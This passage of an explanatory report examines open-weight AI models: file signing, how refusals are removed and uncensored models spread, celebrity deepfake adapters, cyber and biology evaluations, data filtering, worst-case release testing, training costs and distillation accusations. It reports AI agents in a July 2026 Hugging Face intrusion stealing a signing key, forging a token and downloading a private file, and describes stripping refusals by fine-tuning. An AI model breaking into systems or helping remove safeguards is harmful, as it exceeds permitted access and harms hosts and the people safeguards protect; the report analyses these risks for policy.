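Users can check for themselves whether a file on Hugging Face has changed. A standard calculation turns any file into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and changing even one weight changes the hash completely. Someone who downloaded a model before July 2026 can compare the hash of that copy with the hash of today's file. The Hub displays hashes for large files, but an intruder who controlled the Hub could replace both the file and its displayed hash.

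A digital signature solves this problem. The developer combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the result with a matching public key. If the developer keeps the secret key away from the hub, an intruder there can't use it to sign an altered file. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a standard in 2025 for signing all of a model's files as one unit. Nvidia signs models in its own catalogue, but signing on the Hub is voluntary.

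A signature is reliable only if its key stays secret. During the July intrusion, the agents obtained a key that Hugging Face used to sign its internal access tokens, and OpenAI reports that they used it to forge a token and download a private file. Someone who stole a developer's key could likewise sign altered weights, and they would pass the signature check.

Provenance records go further than signatures because they can list the base model, data and code a developer used, and they can be signed to show who made them. This would help to trace everything built on a faulty model, which the Hub's voluntary base-model tags do only partly. But the record is still the developer's own claim. A developer who planted a backdoor can sign the model and leave the backdoor out of the record, and one who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages wouldn't know to mention them.

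The original developer's signature also doesn't match a converted copy of a model, such as a quantised one, because the copy contains different numbers. Since Qwen leaves nearly all GGUF conversions to others, most people who run its models at home could at best check the signature of whoever converted the file. To confirm that the converter changed nothing else, they would have to download the original, repeat the conversion with the same software and settings, and compare the results.

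## What happens to safeguards once weights are public?

Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The developer of a closed model keeps many of them outside the model, on its own servers. It can scan requests as they arrive, block a dangerous answer before the user sees it, and close the account of someone who keeps asking for malware. When people get around a filter, the developer can fix the filter for all users at once. It can also withdraw a model that turns out to be too dangerous.

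Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the publisher doesn't see their requests, has no account to close and can't make them install a safer version. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, describes this loss of control as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that a company hosting an open-weight model for paying customers can still watch for misuse. But anyone who wants to avoid being watched can download the model instead.

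Safeguards on closed models also fail. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence and to make sexual images of children. But a developer that learns of such a case can try to prevent the next one.

### Refusals don't last

An open-weight model comes with one safeguard, its training to refuse certain requests. This refusal behavior is stored in the weights, so further training can remove it.

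Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its safeguards. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) reports how often small models produced toxic text. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so in 7.8 per cent of its outputs, and the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions did so in 4.1 per cent. After the researchers fine-tuned the second version on ordinary, harmless examples, its rate rose to 7.3 per cent, which erased most of the improvement. (They also used a copy stored at 4 bits, which may explain part of the change.) The same fine-tuning slightly lowered Llama 2's rate, from 6.3 to 5.8 per cent. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions therefore can't know whether the original safety results still hold unless it tests the model again. Kapoor and colleagues note that closed models have the same weakness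 when their developers let customers fine-tune them. Those developers, however, can refuse the training data or shut down the fine-tuned model.

Many people deliberately remove a model's refusals and publish the result as "uncensored". *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) describes a search of the Hub for such models from January 2024 to early March 2026, with a language model used to sort the results. It found 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies of them, 547 merges and 178 training datasets, which together made up about half a per cent of the Hub. A tool that automates removing refusals came out in November 2025. About 89 new originals appeared each month before then, and about 338 a month afterwards.

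An earlier count that used different methods found a similar number of uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) traced how models on the Hub descend from one another and identified 11,598 uncensored ones among more than 700,000, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. A few popular models probably account for most of those downloads, as elsewhere on the Hub. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested 20 uncensored models on prompts about matters such as election disinformation and crime. They complied with far more of the unsafe prompts than unmodified models, which complied with 19.2 per cent.

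Deleting an uncensored model has little effect once others have copied it. 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, in formats for home computers, and published the copies under their own Hugging Face accounts. Copies also circulate on Ollama. But three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies, and one of these, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. The models may well survive the loss of such an account, but the supply of versions for home computers depends on fewer people than the number of copies suggests.

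It is harder to establish what people do with these models, because they run them in private. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model and classed 411 of them (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious, for example because they were meant for fraud or writing malware. The rest could be used for good or bad ends, and the largest group were plain chatbots. A malicious program on GitHub has not necessarily been used in an attack, and nobody knows how many people ran these. NPR reports a few cases, including someone in an extremist chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing.

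### Sexual deepfakes

The best evidence of actual harm from shared models concerns fake pictures of real people. With a small set of photographs and a good home computer, anyone can train an adapter that makes an image generator draw a particular person. Anyone who downloads the adapter can then make any number of pictures of that person without knowing how to train one.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute studied these models in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) without generating any images. On Civitai, the hub for image generators, they found 34,439 models that uploaders had labelled "Celebrity", which people had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Uploaders applied the label loosely, in one case to a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women.

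The researchers also went through 15,349 variants of two popular families of image generator, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and judged from each name and description whether it was meant to depict a real person. They left out variants that hardly anyone used. They counted 2,081 deepfake models, of which 96 per cent targeted women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these, or 18 per cent of the variants studied there, and Hugging Face hosted 197, or 4 per cent. People quickly put new base models to the same use. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December 44 per cent of the new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people.

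These figures don't show how many of the pictures were sexual. Only 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy" and very few the tag "nude", but Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such words. Some descriptions made a sexual purpose clear, and 14 of the 100 most downloaded models depicted pornography performers. Hawkins and colleagues found no sign in the descriptions that the people depicted had consented. Their count also leaves out privately shared models.

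Open weights make this problem worse. The developer of a closed image generator can try to block requests for nudity or for named people, though imperfectly, but a user who runs an open-weight generator on their own computer can leave those filters out.

### Cyber attacks

Most of the evidence on cyber attacks is about what models could do. In July 2026 AISI compared two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. It estimated that the two trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

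The lower end of the estimate comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The upper end comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network called "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models even when it was released, so its lag on this test was longer than the headline figure. AISI gives the network results less weight because it used fewer networks than tasks.

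The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Refusals did little to hinder the testers, who only had to ask again when DeepSeek's model declined a few tasks.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a different index, from the research group Epoch AI, and puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. AISI warns that its own results allow no conclusions about other capabilities. The lag in cyber skills is thus a poor guide to the lag in biology or in general ability, and the lag in general ability depends on the tests used.

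Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten tries. Three months earlier, the first closed model had just done so and no open-weight model had. But a single success can make the gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models look much smaller than it is. On a test that involved exploiting 41 known flaws in part of Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

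None of these results is evidence of a real attack. The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had left a route open. OpenAI's closed models carried out the best-documented AI break-in of 2026, at Hugging Face.

### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner and harder to interpret. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the leading models did better than people with doctorates at answering open-ended biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed. Open-weight models may not be far behind. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 trailed two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by only a few months on cyber and biology tasks set by the safety non-profit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks with possible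 harmful uses.

Making a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practice as well as information. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which a language model didn't significantly improve people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone. They add that information may not be the main obstacle. Today's open-weight models have long overtaken the models in those studies, so the results are only weakly reassuring. The newer tests measure the models' answers, but not what a beginner with bad intentions could do with them in a laboratory. This evidence can't show whether the risk is small or serious.

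### The argument from marginal risk

People who think the dangers of open weights are exaggerated often point out that criminals already have search engines, hacking tools and photo editors. Kapoor and colleagues turned this objection into a six-step method for assessing marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. They applied the method to two threats.

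| Step | Finding flaws in software automatically | Sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the threat and who is behind it | Hackers, criminal groups or states | People targeting someone they know or a public figure |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Photo editing and face-swapping; one chat bot had made over 100,000 such images |
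| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Websites can remove images, but the software runs at home |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | None known in early 2024 | Models tuned to particular people, easy for beginners to use, with real victims |
| 5. Ask how easily new defences could cope | Defenders can use the same models | Hard for general image models, feasible for models made for the purpose |
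| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep the better tools and invest in them | Models already released stay in use even if later ones are safer |

They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. Some, for example, described a threat at length without comparing it with what people could already do. Much of the disagreement about open models arose because authors had considered different steps.

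The figures from Civitai support Kapoor and colleagues' judgement on sexual images. Their judgement on software flaws is now more than two years old and depends on the assumptions in the last row. They acknowledged that the balance between attackers and defenders might change as models improve, and that their method can't weigh risks against benefits or anticipate dangers nobody has thought of.

### When a closed developer holds a capability back

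*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that an open release adds minimal risk if the capability is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. In debates, people often reduce this to the claim that an open release adds little risk if closed models can already do the same thing. That version ignores cost and access. For example, OpenAI released the closed model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but restricted its cyber functions, so most attackers can't use them.

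The functions seem worth restricting. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor took it over in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the cost of a typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra at $168. It also lists reasons for caution: nobody was defending the network, its software lacked recent security updates, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended.

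OpenAI said that it had released the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with stricter protection against high-risk cyber requests and that users need extra vetting for wider access, according to the Turkish broadcaster's report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. If an open-weight model now matched Astra, it would give that capability to everyone whom OpenAI turns away, even though it would add nothing to what the best AI can do. The marginal risk would be large, because it should be measured against what attackers can actually get, which for most of them is a filtered closed model or an older open one.

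Peter Haigh, a deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects open models to reach Astra's level in cyber attacks during 2027, based on an assumed lag of four to six months, Help Net Security reports. AISI's July estimate of a four to seven month lag, counted from September 2026, gives January to April 2027. Open models could take longer. AISI cautioned that its estimate doesn't predict whether they will repeat the large jumps that closed models made from April 2026 onwards, and Kimi K3's failures on the Chrome test suggest that they hadn't by July.

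Restricting a capability may lengthen the lag. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak at cyber attacks because its developer, Moonshot, trained it on the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, whose filters block advanced attack requests. An American official has accused Moonshot of this. The accusation is unproven, but the mechanism is plausible because a developer can't copy answers that a model never gives to the public.

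Defenders can also use the delay. If companies fix the flaws that Astra can find before an open model can find them too, the open release will add less risk. Haigh advises organisations to install security updates within hours and take old systems offline, and the added risk in 2027 depends partly on how many do so. Restrictions on closed models can also fail, and some governments can probably build models that can find such flaws themselves.

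The method of Kapoor and colleagues still works, because it allows for a comparison with a restricted release and takes defences into account. The popular short version is flawed because it counts anything a closed model can do as available to everyone. Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 conclusion that the cyber risk was low shouldn't be applied to an open model as capable as Astra. Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

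### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Because trained refusals are so easy to remove, some researchers have tried to make models that never learn the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this for biological threats. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data cleaned by an automatic filter. The filter searched for suspicious terms and sent the documents containing them to a small model for a closer check. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

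The researchers then attacked their own models by training them further on text related to biological threats, using up to 300 million tokens and 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing methods, which developers apply after the main training. Filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

This is a much better result than refusal training can offer, but a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or the model finds it with a search tool. Filtering therefore does less to hinder an attacker who already has the right documents. The models were also small by current standards, and a larger one might infer more of what the filter removed.

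Rathi and Radford followed this up in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep. Filtering worked better as models grew. An unfiltered model could match their largest filtered models in medicine with only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. These were still smaller than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so the trend may not continue at the size of GLM-5.2.

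Filtering is more practical for biology than for hacking. A model can be useful to most people without knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but the knowledge needed to attack software is largely the knowledge needed to write and repair it. A developer who filtered it out would have a poor programming model, and many customers want models for programming. Filtering also doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

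### Testing the worst case before release

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make its gpt-oss models as dangerous as it could, and measured how dangerous they became, before releasing the models in August 2025. Testing whether the models refused harmful requests would have shown little, since users could remove the refusals. OpenAI trained one version on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles of the kind used in security competitions. It kept both versions private.

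OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the larger model up to "High", the level at which OpenAI's own rules require stronger safeguards. Its internal safety advisers concluded that an attacker could not do this, even with OpenAI's training methods, which the company considers the best in the field. Wallace and colleagues report that the modified models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below "High" in both fields.

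The other question was whether the release would advance what open models can do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that gpt-oss might advance these capabilities slightly, and OpenAI published the weights.

This is a stricter test than most open-weight models get, and other developers could copy it. Its weakness is that OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what counted as passing. The result also dates from August 2025, and attackers will find better training methods and tools to use on the same weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm a model can do later, and recommends setting conditions in advance that trigger a new evaluation. Developers can't recall a released model, but a new evaluation can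 help them warn defenders and make decisions about the next release.

Comparing each model with the open models already available also lets danger build up, because each release can pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the last and then becomes part of the comparison for the next. If ten releases in a row each raised the danger by 5 per cent, each would look harmless, but together they would raise it by 63 per cent. A fixed limit such as OpenAI's "High" level avoids this problem, provided the developer doesn't move it.

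### What defenders and researchers gain

Open weights also help people who work against these harms. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 attack after the filters on closed models blocked its requests. A researcher told NPR that police can use a model that doesn't refuse requests to simulate a terrorist plot. Hospitals and banks can also run a downloaded model without sending patients' or customers' data to anyone else.

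Security researchers told NPR that companies using the best closed models to find and repair flaws may keep an advantage over attackers using open ones. Organisations with access to the closed models' restricted functions get that advantage first. A small firm or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may not have that access, so an open model would help them more.

Safety research depends on weights more directly. To study how a model represents a lie, or where a refusal comes from, researchers have to read and change its weights, which a paid interface doesn't allow. An AISI team that works on such questions uses open-weight models for part of its research. The experiments on fine-tuning and toxicity also needed access to weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed developers regularly retire old models, so nobody can repeat the experiments published on them, and that their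 filters rule out some studies. One group, for example, needed a model without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including when they are abusive.

Outsiders can also check a developer's claims if they have the weights. The American government tested DeepSeek's models on its own machines without asking the company. By contrast, AISI needed a version of Astra with the safeguards off to measure what the model can do, and only OpenAI could supply it. Most universities, unlike a government institute, can't arrange that kind of access.

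Not all of these benefits require developers to release their newest and most capable models immediately. Researchers can learn a lot about refusals or hidden behaviour from an 8-billion-parameter model that nobody considers dangerous, and they can still use a model released a year late to repeat experiments. But some abilities appear only in the largest models. A developer could give vetted researchers access to the weights of those models on secure machines before deciding whether to publish them. That would preserve much of the safety research, but not the privacy and independence that users get from having their own copy.

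## What does it cost to build open and closed models, and who pays?

A developer that gives away a model's weights has usually spent millions of dollars making them. Estimates of that cost differ enormously, partly because people count different things. The narrowest count covers only the final training run, which produces the weights that the developer releases. The developer also has to pay for:

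- failed runs, experiments and models that it never releases;
- data, which it collects, buys or generates;
- researchers and engineers;
- chips and data centres, whether it buys or rents them.

Running the finished model for customers is a further cost, and company accounts often combine it with the cost of training under "compute", meaning time on processors. Awesome Capital (2026) reproduces estimates by the research group Epoch AI that compute of both kinds made up 57 to 70 per cent of 2025 spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu).

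### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known training cost comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the total hours its Nvidia H800 processors ran by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
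| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pre-training gives a model its general abilities, and post-training teaches it to answer questions and do particular tasks. DeepSeek's pre-training took a little under two months on 2,048 processors.

Some people doubted these numbers, but they are plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, which gives

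6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

To finish in 2.664 million processor-hours, each H800 would have to do about 340 trillion operations a second, which is 23 to 35 per cent of its top speed, depending on the number format. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent for ordinary training, so DeepSeek's engineers would have needed to be good but not extraordinary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a different formula and got 2.5 million hours.

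The $5.6 million covers only part of the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek says in its report that the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation removes one part of a design to measure how much it contributed.) The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of obtaining data. The $2 rent stands in for the price of the hardware, but a company that wants 2,048 processors available all year also has to pay for them between training runs. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which made the figure famous, needed further training on top of V3.

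Denain and Wu estimated how much of three other companies' research compute went into the final training runs of released models. The totals for the two Chinese companies come from documents they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and the total for OpenAI is an estimate.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share used for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
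| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

If the final training run made up a similar share of DeepSeek's compute spending on V3, that spending totaled between $25 million and $58 million, excluding salaries. This estimate is rough because the shares cover each company's whole output for a year and have wide margins of error.

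OpenAI spent most of its $5 billion on experiments, data generation and basic research, which DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out. The 900-fold gap between the two figures therefore overstates how much cheaper DeepSeek's model was. OpenAI's final training runs cost about $500 million, 90 times as much as DeepSeek's, and covered several models, including the very large GPT-4.5.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the same year, is a fairer comparison. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), training it took 30.84 million hours on slightly better processors, and it performed no better than DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's remarkable achievement was to use roughly one-eleventh of the processor time.

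### What other developers have disclosed

Ai2 has published the most complete accounts of costs of any developer. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors. At $2 an hour for each processor, that comes to $2.75 million. Ai2 counted elapsed time because counting only pre-training hours would miss interruptions and repeated tests. The final stage lost at least a day to instability.

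In a later paper, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) also counted experiments. They found that developing the whole Olmo 3 family, with two sizes and two versions of each, took 8.34 million GPU-hours. Final runs used 1.49 million of these, and the other 82 per cent went into failed runs, tests of settings and trials of different data. That share was about 50 per cent in the team's earlier work, which focused on pre-training. Each new stage of training adds choices to test, and experiments took more than 91 per cent of the hours in every stage after pre-training.

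| Model | GPU-hours | At $2 an hour | Experiments included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | $61.7 million | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.79 million | $5.6 million | no |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million | $4.2 million | no |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 1.38 million | $2.8 million | no |
| Olmo 3, whole family | 8.34 million | $16.7 million | yes |

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives the hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They are low for a model of its quality, and OpenAI could presumably draw on research it had already paid for while developing its closed models.

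Even the last row leaves out salaries and another 4.9 million hours that Ai2 used to generate training data on Frontier, a US Department of Energy supercomputer with AMD processors. Morrison and colleagues list these hours separately because an hour on those chips isn't equivalent to an hour on an H100.

Reasoning models have made the later stages of training more expensive. The model generates long attempts at problems, software marks them, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour successful attempts. Olmo's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Generating them took 87 per cent of the energy used in post-training specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the processors that adjusted the weights were idle about three-quarters of the time while they waited for new attempts. This post-training used 17 times as much energy as that of the ordinary version. DeepSeek-V3's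 $10,000 for post-training is therefore a poor guide to what developers now spend.

Small models are still cheap to train. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model with 2 billion parameters that a small laboratory trained on gaming graphics cards for less than $5,090. Training took about 22,500 GPU-hours, so the laboratory must have valued each GPU-hour at 23 cents or less. At DeepSeek's rate of $2 per GPU-hour, the same work would cost $45,000. Any training cost in dollars depends as much on the assumed price of a GPU-hour as on the number of hours.

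No developer of a leading closed model has published anything like Ai2's accounts, so outsiders have to estimate. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) lists xAI's closed model Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 150 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. At DeepSeek's efficiency and hourly price, Grok 4's final training run would have cost roughly $800 million. For Anthropic, only company-wide totals are available. According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, it spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025.

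### Training on closed models' answers

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers keep their costs down by copying through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely do this with their own models, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid.

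OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. According to The News, OpenAI alleged that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used other companies' routing services to hide their origin, and that employees had written code to collect model outputs automatically.

Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it traced the activity to the companies, and in some cases to named staff, through network addresses, payment methods and details attached to the requests. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.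 In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, Tom's Hardware reported.

The US government joined the accusations on 8 September, when the NSA, an intelligence agency, issued an advisory with the FBI and the national cybersecurity agency. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory named the four companies already accused, along with StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they build models. The advisory also pointed out that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

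DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax didn't immediately respond to Reuters in February, and four of the six companies named in September didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press (2026). Moonshot has since denied that distillation explains the gains in Kimi K3 and credited changes to the model's design, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation a normal technical and commercial matter, but neither the ministry's reply nor Moonshot's addresses the fake accounts.

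Chinese researchers have published papers about training models on the outputs of American models. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In one project, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model further. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 to make training material in other languages for small Qwen models.

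The evidence for the secret campaigns is weaker. It comes from the US government and the companies that say they are the victims, and nobody independent has published a check of it. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it uses the findings to argue for tighter chip export controls, as The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures* notes. Still, some large-scale collection probably took place, because the accusations are specific, two rival companies have made similar ones, and the accused have replied with little more than general denials.

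A closed model's answers can't replace pre-training, which took 96 per cent of the processor time for DeepSeek's V3. Even if each of MiniMax's 13 million alleged exchanges was 10,000 tokens long, they would total 130 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the text on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. Such answers are much more useful in post-training, where a few thousand good examples can change how a model behaves. They can also spare a developer many experiments, because the closed developer has already found out what works.

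Denain and Wu looked for this second saving. A company that copies should need fewer experiments, so it should spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, but it falls to about 12 per cent when MiniMax's video generator is excluded, and Z.ai's is only slightly higher than OpenAI's. Data from only three companies can't confirm or rule out a large saving, but they do show that followers still run many experiments of their own.

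Better evidence came when American companies tightened their defences. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is one anonymous source, but it suggests that distillation mattered to at least one leading open-weight developer. An American official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people who know the developers' operations called it one factor among several, which is more consistent with the cost calculations.

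### Who pays for weights that anyone can have

Alibaba gives away the weights of some Qwen models and sells cloud computing, including paid access to Qwen. A programmer who has learned to work with Qwen at home may later rent Alibaba's servers to run it. Rival cloud companies can host the same open models and take some of that business, which may be why Alibaba didn't release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its trillion-parameter flagship of 2025.

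Nvidia and AMD have a simpler reason to publish models. They sell chips, and every model needs chips, no matter who made it. A free model that runs well on a company's newest processors helps advertise them. Nvidia's 4-bit version of GLM-5.2, for instance, runs only on its Blackwell chips.

DeepSeek and Mistral AI sell access to models whose weights they also publish, so anyone else with enough processors can compete with them. Mistral now charges companies that resell access to its largest model, but DeepSeek's MIT licence lets them do so for free. DeepSeek has a rich parent, though, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that bans on advanced chips were.

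Investors pay for the models that younger companies build. Luong observes that a popular open model quickly makes a new company known and helps it attract staff, customers and capital. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong, more than four times what it had spent on research compute in a year, and its share price doubled on the first day. Money raised this way can finance several models, but shareholders will eventually want it back.

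Public funders and non-profits pay for research and for things that the market neglects. Ai2 used a government supercomputer to generate data, and a few smaller states have paid for national models such as Switzerland's Apertus. Chinese authorities subsidise the industry on a larger scale. According to Luong, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, and several cities and provinces have put millions into open-source AI. The government also helps customers pay for access to models. Some of this support achieves little. Data centres in the three regions with cheap power were using only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity.

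### Do low prices, uptake and iteration feed each other?

Luong, an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, argues that open release gives China an advantage that grows by itself. Cheap, freely available models attract users, who adapt them and publish the results. Other developers learn from these and make better models, which attract more users. In a second loop, factories that use AI produce data about real work, which is used to improve their models. She concludes that export controls on chips are misdirected, because small models for factories don't need the best chips.

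Good evidence supports the early steps of the first loop. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and scored the same on a widely used index of ability. Downloads and derivatives of Chinese models have grown as Luong describes. But price can't be the whole explanation, because the weights of Meta's Llama were also free when Qwen overtook it. Qwen's many sizes and looser licence probably helped. Luong also says Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software, so the low prices may partly reflect what developers can charge at home.

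The argument that derivatives lead to better base models is much weaker. Luong's main example is a video-captioning model that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's models. The captioning model was the most downloaded large model on the Hub in late 2025. ByteDance avoided the cost of pre-training, but the paper gives no evidence that its work improved Alibaba's next model. People who run Alibaba's Qwen models on their own computers send no data back to the company. Most Qwen derivatives are small adapters, and most uploads go almost unused, so Alibaba can learn little from the typical derivative.

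Ideas spread through open models. DeepSeek made very large mixture-of-experts models popular among open developers. But Americans can read the same papers and download the same weights. Epoch AI argues that copying doesn't necessarily favour the poorer side, because companies with more compute can copy those with less, especially if the models are open. Cursor built its programming model on a Chinese one and published nothing in return. Sharing ideas this way may well speed up everyone's progress without giving China a lasting lead.

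As evidence for the factory loop, Luong describes a plant in Guangdong where cameras and AI reduced repairs by 20 per cent and saved about $140,000 a year, but she doesn't show that the plant's data ever reached a model developer. She also quotes a founder of Z.ai who called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". The loop is still mostly a forecast, though it is possible, and China's huge manufacturing sector would make it valuable.

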